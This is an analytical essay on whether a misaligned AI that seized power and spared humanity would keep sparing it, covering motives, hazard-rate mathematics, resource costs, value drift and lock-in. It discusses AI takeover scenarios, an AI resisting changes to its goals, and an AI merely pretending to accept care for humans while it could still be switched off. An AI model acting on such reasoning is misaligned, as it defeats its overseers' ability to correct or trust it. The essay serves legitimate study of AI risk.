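# Would a Misaligned AI That Spared Humans Keep Sparing Them?

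## What it means to be spared, and for how long

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth. Some people who expect a takeover do not expect human extinction. They think the AI systems might leave humans alive because the systems care a little about people, because someone offers them something in return for sparing people, or because killing people brings no advantage. After a takeover, though, no court or army could enforce such an arrangement on humanity's behalf, and it would have to hold for centuries or millions of years. Whether humans would survive the takeover is therefore a separate question from whether they would go on surviving after it.

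A misaligned AI system has goals that differ from what its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Or a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

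To take over, a misaligned AI would also have to be capable enough to act on its goals against human wishes. In February 2026 the review found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level a system would need to escape human control. It also recorded wide disagreement among experts about whether any system will ever escape. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines the risks of letting AI systems run AI research, cites misaligned agents that have since tried to hack government websites and outside companies, though such attempts are still far short of a takeover.

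*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "takeover" for cases where misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. The definition excludes AIs that acquire power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. A broader term, loss of control, covers any AI that operates outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even when regaining control is impossible, humans need not go extinct, though the loss of control would be "locked-in indefinitely". Humanity's loss of power would then be permanent, but its survival could remain as uncertain as before, because an AI that nobody can remove could still change how it treats humans.

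Sparing humans means leaving them alive after a takeover, in any condition and for any reason. The survivors might live in a reserve, in captivity, or as a small remnant in some remote place, or they might exist as digital copies of human minds.

People disagree about which of these outcomes count as survival. Redwood Research counts a digital copy as survival if the person consents to the copying or would accept it on reflection. It counts forced modification as death if it turns someone into an extremely different person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, raise a related case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It. An AI might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to its own taste, much as nature lovers might edit out parasites if they could. The period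 also matters. Redwood Research's estimate of extinction covers only the first 300 years after takeover.

### Reasons an AI might have for sparing people

The simplest reason to spare humans is intrinsic care, which means valuing human survival for its own sake. Redwood Research thinks an AI could well end up with a little of it, which might be enough because keeping people alive would take such a small share of the AI's resources. One form of this hope is that AIs would protect humans as conservationists protect species. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, also from If Anyone Builds It, that the urge to conserve looks like an accident of human psychology, and that an AI would more probably have strange desires of its own.

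A rule against killing is a separate motive from caring about humans in particular. A commenter on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AIs trained on human culture may come to respect the boundaries of any being that counts morally. Such an AI would leave humans alone because they were already there, and would do the same for a race of octopus people, but it would have no urge to create humans if none existed. Another commenter's estimate of how many people a takeover would kill excludes cases where the AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan but does nothing to continue civilisation afterwards. An AI could do this without breaking a rule against killing, and humanity would still be gone in little more than a century.

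An AI might also spare humans because they are useful. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would have to be the best way for the AI to achieve something it wants. They point to chess, where a human with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than an AI alone. Soares's essay uses horses to distinguish being useful from being cared about. The horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile, and the remaining horses are there because some people like them.

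A fourth possibility is that AIs would respect human property as part of the property system they use among themselves. This view is most often associated with the economist Robin Hanson. In the comments on Soares's essay, a critic of Hanson says Hanson expects AI power to be widely spread, property rights to hold throughout, and humans to retire peacefully.

Outside parties might reward an AI for sparing humans. Redwood Research mentions that the reward could come from aliens the AI eventually meets, or through acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on its prediction of what the other would do in return. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* adds that an AI might spare its makers for the sake of its reputation, so that it can live peacefully with other civilisations or avoid their retaliation. The essay also points out that an AI that weighs only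 the effects of its actions would have no reason for restraint "when our utility expires".

The last reason an AI might spare humans is that it would gain nothing by killing them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, because agents with clashing goals have often reached arrangements that stop short of catastrophe. But an AI with no reason to kill people may also have no reason to protect them. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* grants that remote populations might live through an attack and pose too little threat for an AI to bother hunting them down. It argues that an expanding AI industry could still harm them, for example by capturing the sun's energy or by covering the Earth's surface with factories and warming it with their waste heat.

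Each reason to spare humans lasts only while certain conditions hold. Many of these conditions must also hold for the AI's successors, meaning AIs that an earlier AI designs, trains or copies and that take over its role.

| Reason for sparing | What would have to stay true |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic care | The AI and its successors go on valuing human survival, and go on meaning by "human" something that humans would recognise |
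| A rule against killing | The rule still applies to humans, and forbids letting them die out as well as killing them |
| Human usefulness | Humans remain the best available means to something the AI wants |
| Respect for property | AIs still need a system of ownership that includes humans, and humans still own enough to live on |
| Payment by outside parties | The AI still expects payment, still wants it, and can earn it only by keeping humans alive |
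| No gain from killing | The AI never needs the space, matter or energy that humans live on, and never comes to see them as a threat |

An AI could have several of these reasons to spare humans at once, so it could keep sparing them even if one reason no longer held. But the reasons are not fully independent. Care for humans and a rule against killing them would both be part of the AI's goals, so a single revision of those goals could remove both.

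### Deciding once and deciding every year

Suppose an AI decides permanently at the moment of takeover whether to spare humans, with a 50% chance that it does. Counting only the risk from the AI, humans then have a 50% chance of being alive a year later and the same chance of being alive a million years later. Now suppose instead that the AI is certain to spare them at first, but each year there is a one in a thousand chance that it changes course. The second case is much better for anyone alive at the time of the takeover. However, the chance that humans are still alive in that case falls to 50% after about 693 years, and from then on it is lower than in the first case.

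The second case goes badly because killing is harder to reverse than sparing. An AI that spares humans can still kill them later, but one that kills them cannot bring them back unless it kept something like stored brains or brain scans from which to revive them. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a mathematical treatment of how anything could last forever, defines non-survival as permanent. If killing is permanent, humans survive only if the AI decides to spare them every time the question comes up.

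Those occasions are sometimes better counted in generations of AI than in calendar years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) separates two kinds of danger from human-made catastrophes. One depends on the current state of technology and builds up for as long as that state lasts. The other comes from developing something new and stops if development stops. An AI that spares humans could pose both, because it might reconsider at any time and might also build a successor that does not share its reasons. If each replacement carries a 1% chance of ending the arrangement, humans have about a 37% chance of still being spared after 100 replacements, whether those take a decade or a million years. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a "misalignment cycle" in which each misaligned system helps to build a more capable misaligned successor, and such a cycle could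 run through many generations quickly.

A decision to spare humans would be permanent only if something kept the AI's goals fixed through every such change, a condition that writers on the long-term future call lock-in. Without it, the AI could later reverse even a sincere decision to spare humans forever.

### The arithmetic of lasting

The hazard rate is the chance that an arrangement that has lasted until a given year ends in that year. If the rate is the same every year, h, the chance of lasting n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same model to AI systems that fail partway through long tasks, and compares it to radioactive decay. An atom's chance of decaying in the next year doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted, and its chance of surviving halves over each fixed interval, called the half-life. At a hazard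 rate of 0.1% a year, the half-life is 693 years, as in the example above.

When the rate changes over time, the chance of survival depends on the sum of the yearly rates, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call cumulative risk. If cumulative risk is X, the chance of survival is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718. A cumulative risk of 1 therefore leaves a 37% chance of survival, and a cumulative risk of 10 leaves about 1 in 22,000.

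| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.00007%, constant | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every century | 49% | 24% | 24% |
| Starts at 1%, but each halving takes twice as long as the one before | 50% | 9% | 0.01% |

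A risk of 0.1% a year would seem reassuring to anyone living under it, since it gives a nine in ten chance of getting through a century, but it leaves no realistic chance of lasting a million years. For an even chance of lasting that long, a constant risk would have to be below about 0.00007% a year, or 1 in 1.4 million. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that humanity's risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. The AI would therefore have to be less dangerous to humans than that upper limit on the risk from all natural threats combined.

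A low enough constant rate of risk can make survival likely over any fixed period. With no end date, no constant rate above zero is low enough, because the cumulative risk grows without limit. Eubanks concludes that the yearly chance of survival has to rise towards certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the exact condition, which is that indefinite survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite.

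The fourth row of the table meets that condition. The rate starts at a frightening 1% and falls smoothly, halving every century, and the yearly dangers over all future time add up to about 1.44. That leaves a 24% chance of lasting indefinitely, and nearly all of the danger comes in the first few centuries. Eubanks has a helpful way to express such sums, which he calls "years at risk": here the whole endless future holds only as much danger as about 144 years at the opening rate. (The 24% covers only what the AI might do. Natural disasters would remain, unless the AI dealt with those as well.)

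A falling rate is not enough if it falls too slowly. In the last row, the rate also starts at 1% and reaches 0.5% after a century, but the next halving takes two centuries and the one after that takes four. The rate keeps falling, but its sum over time grows without limit, so the chance of survival falls toward zero. Someone living in the first century could hardly tell these last two cases apart.

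Spreading people out would help less than one might hope. Eubanks gives the example of data copied onto hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in a given year. If the owner adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But this holds only if the drives fail independently. If there is any constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the drives together, the data's chance of lasting forever is zero. Ten human settlements under one AI would share the risk that it changes its policy, so they would lack the independence that ten unrelated rulers would provide.

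Over the longest spans, people's survival depends on whether the yearly danger keeps falling fast enough. If the AI has a strong reason to keep people alive when it takes over, the danger starts low. The danger in later years depends on what happens to that reason as the AI and its circumstances change, and some reasons seem likely to weaken. If people survive because they are useful, for example, every improvement in the machines that could replace them increases the danger.

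## Arguments from cost: what sparing humans takes, now and later

People who expect a misaligned AI to spare humans often start from how little it would have to give up. Published estimates put the matter, energy or time it would give up to keep people alive at around a billionth of its resources or less. If that amount rises later, though, an AI could stop sparing people even if its values hadn't changed since takeover.

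### How small the cost is

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave one of the best-known figures in a comment on Soares's essay. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding a delay. Building factories as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano thought that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year. He considered the energy it could get by harvesting plants and animals negligible by comparison.

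Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes on takeover deaths for Redwood Research, reaches a similar result. He estimates that sparing humans would delay the AI probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year, and that it would lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. This assumes the AI expands at full speed until it can build shelters, pauses to move people into them, then resumes. Preserving the Earth's surface as well would take longer, probably under a year and in any case under three. Keeping people only as digital copies might reduce the loss to nearer a trillionth.

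The step from months of delay to billionths of resources lost comes from cosmology. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so galaxies beyond a certain distance are already out of reach, even at the speed of light. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts that distance at about 16.6 billion light-years and treats every delay as reducing it. Waiting a year reduces it by one light-year. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the share of reachable matter lost is about 3 ÷ 16.6 billion, or 1 part in 5.5 billion. For a month's delay, the loss is about 1 part in 66 billion. Both fall inside Christiano's range, and a trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days.

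In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight, rather than time, an AI would lose by sparing Earth. He imagines that the AI has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and leaves a hole for Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius r, about 6,400 km, at a distance d of about 150 million km. The disc has an area of πr² and the whole sphere at that distance has an area of 4πd², so Earth catches r²/(4d²) of the Sun's light, which is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 part in 2.2 billion.

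The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford to. He uses the analogy only against the argument that the solar system is so large that an AI would leave Earth alone even if it cared nothing for humans. An AI that did care about humans would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so everyone alive could be powered by 800 gigawatts, which is far less than the sunlight that falls on Earth.

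Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* thought he had picked the wrong request. One estimated that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, a little under 0.1% of his wealth. Another imagined that you founded a company that earned you $77 a year, that Arnault seized it and made it vastly more profitable, and that you now ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree, though the commenter granted that an AI might not. Christiano similarly argues that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources (about $100 a year) on the environment, on strangers they barely care about, and on gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

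These replies don't refute Yudkowsky's narrow point, because each gives the AI a motive that he assumed it lacked. If sparing humans takes few resources, even a weak motive is enough, but the AI still needs some motive to do it.

### A hole in the collectors

The figure of 1 part in 2.2 billion holds only if the gap follows Earth around its orbit. *Welfare biology and AI* works through the geometry for a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. At any moment, only the collectors directly between the Sun and Earth block Earth's light. To keep that line clear, each collector would need sensors and thrusters to move aside as Earth came round.

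A simpler design leaves a permanent gap along the whole of Earth's path, so the collectors can be plain mirrors. The gap is a ring about 0.005 degrees wide, the width of Earth as seen from the Sun, and it covers about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, or 1 part in 25,000. It gives up far more sunlight than a moving hole because the whole ring stays open, while Earth is only ever in one place. If r is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, the ring takes up r/d of the sphere and the moving hole takes up r²/4d², so the ring is 4d/r times larger, or about 94,000 times.

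These figures are calculated as if the Sun were a point, but it is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth. For people on Earth to see its whole disc, a moving hole at Mercury's distance would have to take up roughly 1 part in 70,000 of the sphere, and a fixed ring-shaped gap would have to take up about 0.7%. Most of the light passing through either gap would miss Earth, and other collectors farther out could catch it. The loss could therefore still be close to Yudkowsky's figure, but only with more construction than his figure implies.

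A gap would also not be enough to keep Earth livable. One of the LessWrong commenters pointed out that the collectors would give off waste heat as infrared radiation, so Earth would receive a similar amount of infrared in addition to its normal sunlight. *Welfare biology and AI* estimates that extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm it by about 0.7 °C. An AI that wanted people to survive on the surface would have to shield Earth from the waste heat or send it in another direction.

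### Why the first months may cost the most

Preserving Earth's sunlight would limit the AI only late in the construction of its solar collectors. *Welfare biology and AI* follows a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which machines take Mercury apart over 31 years to build the collectors. Each batch of collectors powers the making of the next, so most of the work happens in the last four years, and Earth's sunlight hardly changes until year 28. The delay from sparing humans comes at the beginning, when the AI's factories are still on Earth among the people.

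In the comments on his essay, Greenblatt argues that this early delay is by far the larger loss. Giving humans an entire star a few decades later, he says, would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the resources available. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that signals sent from Earth now will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, so one star is about 5 × 10⁻²² of the total, which is consistent with his figure.

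| What sparing humans takes | Cost in stars | Share of all reachable stars |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying expansion by a month | about 30 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Delaying expansion by a year | about 360 billion | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sunlight for Earth through a moving gap | 0.00000000045 | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Sunlight for Earth through a fixed ring | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Leaving humans the whole Sun | 1 | 5 × 10⁻²² |

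A month's delay loses the AI the equivalent of 30 billion Suns, and a year's delay loses it nearly two galaxies the size of the Milky Way. On these numbers, an AI that has waited for humans to get into shelters has already given up almost everything that sparing them will ever require. One commenter who had been sceptical of Greenblatt came to agree with him on this point, that leaving humans one star was not a big deal and that the initial slowdown was what mattered.

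One of the more hopeful arguments that sparing would last is that an early sacrifice is evidence about the AI's values. An AI deciding in year 500 whether to keep humans alive would consider only what it would still have to give up, not what it had already given up. But if it had knowingly given up 30 billion stars to keep people alive, it must have valued their survival at more than 30 billion stars, and it would be strange for it to kill them later to gain one. Either its values would have to change or a star would have to become billions of times more useful to it.

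The argument works only if the AI actually faced that choice, and it might not have. If it had no interest in distant galaxies, it would lose almost nothing from a month's delay, and we would learn almost nothing from its accepting one. Or it might have built its first factories somewhere remote, so that people never held it up. Greenblatt limits the claim to patient AIs that don't prefer resources close to Earth. An AI that was impatient or racing against rivals might count a month's delay as a loss of far more than one part in a million, and could well kill people at the start. If it didn't, its restraint would need some explanation other than a small loss from waiting.

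### What could raise the cost later

All the figures for sunlight depend on the AI leaving the Sun in place. The Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light-years of Earth, and it burns its fuel whether or not anyone collects the light. An AI that wanted the matter for computers, or wanted to save the fuel, could try to take the Sun apart. To leave Earth its sunlight, it would then have to give up the whole star rather than a tiny fraction of the star's light. Reaching that point might take a long time, because lifting all of the Sun's matter out of its gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in tens of millions of years. However, an AI with its own fusion reactors might not have to wait for the Sun to supply that energy.

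The AI could also remove only part of the Sun. SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues that any AI planning billions of years ahead would want a smaller and dimmer Sun. For stars somewhat heavier than the Sun, brightness is roughly proportional to mass to the power of 3.5, so a star with half the mass shines about one-eleventh as brightly and lasts 5.7 times as long. Fuel saved for later may also support more computation, because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls in proportion to temperature. A computer running at 3 degrees above absolute zero could in principle do a hundred times as much with the same energy as one at room temperature. The essay appeared on LessWrong, where the moderators judged it below their standard for new authors, and its claim that nearly every long-lived AI would behave this way goes well beyond its evidence. The physics is ordinary, though, and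 dimming the Sun would freeze Earth even if the AI did it to make humanity last longer.

New uses for matter would increase what an AI gives up by sparing humans, even if humans consumed no more than before. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay supposes that a kilogram of matter could perform 10³⁵ operations a second and that a modest human life takes up a hundred times the person's body weight. In one second, the matter supporting that life could then perform about 10³⁹ operations, which the commenter equates to three billion years of work by every computer now in existence. The figure of 10³⁵ is a rough guess about machines nobody can build. Until somebody can, the AI would give up much less by leaving that matter to humans, so on this view the amount it gives up grows with each improvement in computing.

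Upkeep takes fewer resources, but it never stops. *Welfare biology and AI* describes how a swarm designed to spare Earth could slowly start to shade it, as collectors failed and drifted out of place and nothing replaced or removed them. If all the collectors' shade fell on Earth, the surface would freeze within months, though the oceans would take centuries to freeze. People in shelters would depend on maintenance even more. One of the LessWrong commenters distinguishes caring a little from caring enough on these grounds. Air and food are readily available on an intact Earth, but they are complicated manufactured goods in an economy that is dismantling the planet. An AI willing to pay only a dollar for a person's survival would not buy them a space habitat.

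Even if an AI left Earth and the Sun alone, humans would not be safe forever, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. In Scientific American's *What Will We Do When the Sun Gets Too Hot*, the astrophysicist Avi Loeb expects it to boil off the oceans in about a billion years. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could delay that. Billions of years later, the Sun will swell and swallow Earth. Loeb suggests living in a huge artificial structure that can adjust its distance from the Sun, and eventually leaving for other stars. Any of this would be easy for an AI that had built a swarm, and humans might even manage it themselves if the AI let them. But if the AI confined people to Earth and then ignored them, they would eventually die there, even if it never took anything from them.

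On even longer timescales, the AI runs out of new places to go. While it is still spreading, it can get more matter by travelling farther. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) describes how the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually cut each cluster of galaxies off from all the others. The small group that includes the Milky Way will be isolated in about 100 billion years. The Sun will have died long before then, so any surviving humans would be living near another star. That star would be one of perhaps a trillion available to whoever ruled the region, compared with one of 2 × 10²¹ earlier.

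Running out of new stars may not make the humans' star more tempting to the AI. If the AI values its trillionth star exactly as much as its first, the shortage changes nothing. The danger comes from an AI that puts its stars to their best uses first and values each additional one less. It could easily spare a star while it had plenty, but would want that star more and more as the others burned out.

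### Shares, prices and rules

The AI spares humans as long as V is greater than C × m, where V is the value it places on human survival, C is the amount of resources that sparing humans uses up, and m is the value to the AI of one more unit of resources. Reflection or a change of goals could lower V. But the AI could stop sparing humans even if V stayed the same, because dismantling the Sun raises C and better computers raise m.

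The value of m might be zero, since an AI with modest goals that it had already met would lose nothing by leaving Earth alone. Yudkowsky thinks this unlikely. He argues that if training gives an AI a hundred different wants, at least one will probably be something it can always do slightly better with slightly more energy. He compares it to a chess program that fights for every pawn. One LessWrong commenter answers with HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its developers rewarded it only for winning, and it takes longer than necessary to finish once it is sure to win. The example shows that not every trained system takes more than it needs, but HexHex had one goal that it could finish, so the example is less reassuring about an AI with many open-ended goals.

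If m is above zero, the effect of a rising cost depends on what kind of preference V stands for. Some AIs might set aside a share of whatever they own for humans. If that share is one billionth, the AI spares humans whenever C is less than a billionth of its wealth, and the arrangement becomes safer as the AI grows richer. A billionth of the reachable stars would give humans two trillion Suns. Even after the galaxies lose contact, an AI with a trillion stars could give humans a thousand. Such an AI could cover every rising cost on the list.

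Humans could lose even a small share of an AI's resources if many other things had similar claims. A billion shares of one billionth each would use up everything the AI has. Commenters raise whales and chimpanzees, which an AI might care about as much as it does about humans. One commenter imagines the AI explaining that if it gave humans an Earth, all the obsolete AIs that came between humans and itself would want one too. Yudkowsky calculates that Arnault would run out of money before he had spent $77 on each of three billion things.

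An AI might instead place a fixed value on human survival. It would then spare humans only while the resources needed to do so were worth less to it than that value. Greater wealth would not change this by itself, but it can help indirectly if each extra star is worth less to the AI than the last, because the resources humans need then become less valuable to it as it grows. An AI that values every star equally would be no more generous with a billion galaxies than with one.

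An AI that never breaks a rule against killing won't kill people to gain a star or even a thousand galaxies, so cost doesn't affect that decision. But cost can still affect how the AI interprets the rule. The rule may leave the AI free to let humanity die out, and it permits moving people into a cramped habitat. The more the AI would gain from the space that humans occupy, the more it would gain from a reading of the rule that let it have that space.

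Commenters on Greenblatt's essay dispute at length whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would set aside a small share of its resources for them, or would spare them only if it valued them more than what it gave up. The first commenter calls it a fallacy to assume that an AI that cares slightly would spend a small percentage of its resources. If preserving Earth means giving up a galaxy, they argue, the AI gives up just as much when that galaxy is only a billionth of its total. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. On this view, an AI would not act on its small preferences unless it also had some special taste for variety.

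Greenblatt replies that by slight care he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how much one has. He thinks people commonly have this kind of care. Even among people who lean towards judging everything by its total benefit, he says, most would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out an alien species when leaving it alone would take so few resources. He concedes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare humans, since to such an AI they are just what happened to be using the atoms first.

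His critics accept that humans behave like this but doubt that AIs would. One thinks giving fixed percentages makes sense for committees and for people with competing impulses, but is a poor model of a system trained to get results. Another thinks that indifference to how much is at stake would severely impair a highly capable mind in other areas. A third adds that the AI might choose the best use for each block of matter separately, in which case humans could come second every time and receive nothing.

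The first commenter also has a model of how long an AI would keep sparing humans. In it, an AI usually picks what it values most but sometimes picks something it values slightly less. If it faces a single choice between preserving Earth and building something it values more, it will sometimes preserve Earth. But if building the alternative takes many steps, the AI can return to what it values more at each step, so a slight preference for preserving Earth almost never decides the result. An AI might therefore say, when asked, that it would rather keep humans, yet reliably fail to keep them over a long project.

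Nobody in the thread has evidence about what a future AI would prefer at this scale. Human behaviour doesn't settle the question, since no human has ever had the option of trading Earth for a galaxy.

A reader of Redwood Research's copy of the essay imagines an AI that assigns −1 to killing a person and +1,000 to using a star. Killing all 8 billion people to use the Sun would lose this AI far more value than it gained, so it would leave them alive. But it would delay its expansion by only about 12 minutes to spare them, because killing everyone is as bad to it as losing 8 million stars, and each second of delay loses about 11,000. If sparing them took longer, it would kill them. These numbers therefore don't support the reader's view that such an AI would also slow its expansion for people.

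### The same values at two different costs

An AI might value human survival at 1 and the full output of a star at 10. Such an AI would not delay its expansion for humans by even a thousandth of a second if that meant losing distant stars, so this example assumes that it wants only the Sun and gave up nothing by sparing people at takeover.

The AI values humans at 1 and a whole star at 10. At first it surrounds the Sun with collectors and leaves a moving gap so that sunlight reaches Earth. This gives up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a star, which the AI values at 0.0000000045. Even a fixed ring-shaped gap, which wastes more sunlight, would mean a loss of only 0.0004. Both losses are far below 1, so the AI spares Earth. Thousands or millions of years later, it learns how to take the Sun apart and use all of it. Leaving Earth its sunlight now means giving up the whole star, and the AI still values humans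 at only 1, so it takes the star.

If those were the only two options, everyone would die without any change in the AI's values. People studying it beforehand could have watched it spare humans for a million years and learned only that it would give up more than a few billionths to do so. They couldn't have learned from its behaviour that the break-even point is a tenth of a star.

A third option is to move people off Earth. Suppose that building a habitat and running it for as long as the star would have lasted uses a thousandth of the star's output. That allowance is generous, since it is more than a hundred billion times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies need.

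| What the AI does | What it gives up | Value of what it gives up | Are humans worth that much to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a moving gap for Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a star | 0.0000000045 | Yes |
| Leaves a fixed ring for Earth | 4 × 10⁻⁵ of a star | 0.0004 | Yes |
| Leaves the Sun intact | 1 star | 10 | No |
| Uses the Sun and keeps humans in a habitat | 0.001 of a star | 0.01 | Yes |

With the habitat available, the AI takes the Sun and keeps people alive in the habitat. It would do so even if it valued them at 100, because the habitat saves the same people for 0.01 instead of 10. An AI that gives up resources for human survival looks for the way that uses the least, so people would lose Earth long before their lives were in danger. An AI that gave humans a share might let them keep Earth because they preferred it.

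The AI could probably also preserve humans with fewer resources than the habitat needs. By Greenblatt's figures, sheltering people takes fewer resources than preserving Earth, and running them as digital copies takes fewer still. Storing a copy without ever running it would take even less, though Greenblatt counts that as death. Which option the AI chooses depends on what it counts as human survival, and if the resources needed increase, it has a reason to settle for an option that takes less.

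## Whether care for humans survives reflection and succession

An AI that moves people from Earth into a habitat has changed its plans for them, but it may value their survival as much as before. Its values could change too, which writers on AI call value drift. This could happen within a single AI through reflection, as it examines, reinterprets and perhaps revises its own goals. It could also happen between generations, if an AI builds a successor that doesn't share its concern for people.

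### Why an AI would guard its goals

An agent that gives up a goal is usually less likely to achieve it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argues that advanced AIs of any design will tend to protect their goals unless someone explicitly counteracts this tendency. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the example of a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. The robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

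Omohundro also expects AIs to modify themselves carefully. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains that a better algorithm would help an AI for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly altered its goals would do harm, by its current standards, for just as long. He therefore expects an AI to study itself closely and write out its goals clearly before it changes anything. Otherwise, an AI that loved books might accept an arsonist's suggestion and end up burning them.

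The same reasoning applies to an AI that cares only slightly about humans. It can foresee that humans would be worse off if it stopped caring, which gives it a slight reason not to stop. But an AI that doesn't care about humans at all has just as good a reason to keep its goals as they are, so goal preservation wouldn't lead it to start caring.

An AI could also put humans at risk by writing out its own goals explicitly. Omohundro points out that the first AIs may hold their goals implicitly, in a complicated algorithm. To make them explicit, an AI would have to decide what a vague concern for people means, and it could easily misstate or omit a minor concern.

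Omohundro allows for a few odd cases in which an AI would want to change its goals. It might delete part of them to save storage if it expected never to use that part. He thinks this is unlikely, though a clause about humans would be a candidate if the AI believed that no humans were left. The AI might also give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

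An AI might also accept new goals under pressure. Omohundro imagines a bankrupt AI that agrees to promote a marketer's products for payment, and a criminal AI that adopts respect for the law to stay out of prison. Similarly, an AI that people could still switch off might agree to care about them. If the change were genuine, the AI would keep protecting its new concern for people after it became too powerful to switch off. However, only pretending to change would serve its original goals better.

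Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But they argue that once an agent has abandoned a goal, the goal is no longer its own, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants and has at no moment acted irrationally. One critic replies that a working AI's goals are whatever drives its decisions, so an AI that considered dropping a goal would predict that the goal would then go unachieved, and would decide to keep it.

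If that reply is right, an AI won't knowingly give up its concern for humans. But it could still lose that concern without knowing it, or revise it while believing it had only understood it better.

### How to keep a goal for a million years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine how long a set of goals could last in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution with AGI could store its goals without losing information, employ AIs that faithfully carry them out, and stop anyone from interfering.

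Storage is the easiest part. Suppose three copies of a record each have a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong. If the copies fail independently, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001%. More efficient codes need less duplication, and similar methods can correct errors in computation. To guard against larger accidents, the institution would keep copies in many distant places and replace any it lost.

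The institution could store whole minds as well as written rules. The writers of the Bible didn't record enough of their views for us to know what they would think of a new technology. But if an AI had learned a goal in detail, its owners could store it and restart it thousands of years later to ask what it thinks.

Error correction doesn't solve the problem of carrying out the goals, because an AI has to keep learning in order to act competently, and what it learns might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards:

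- The institution could frequently reset its AIs to a state that it has tested thoroughly.
- AIs that have learned little could supervise the ones that have learned a lot, and block any dangerous action.
- For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them compare their conclusions.
- It could inspect an AI's internal computations for signs that its goals had changed.

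If a line of thought kept making the copies' values drift, the institution could ban it. An institution that feared drift enough could stop all progress in philosophy, and even in technology. Its values could then last even if they were incoherent, because nobody would be allowed to find the flaw.

Avoiding reflection could protect a concern for humans that wouldn't stand up to scrutiny, but an AI that cared mainly about other things probably wouldn't avoid it just for humans' sake. It would also have to fear that reflection would damage its main goals.

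The last requirement is to prevent interference. An institution with overwhelming military and economic power could make enough loyal AIs to far outnumber people, and could have one watch each person all the time. Disasters that darken the sky would not destroy machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy. The main exception is an encounter with aliens, who might be just as powerful.

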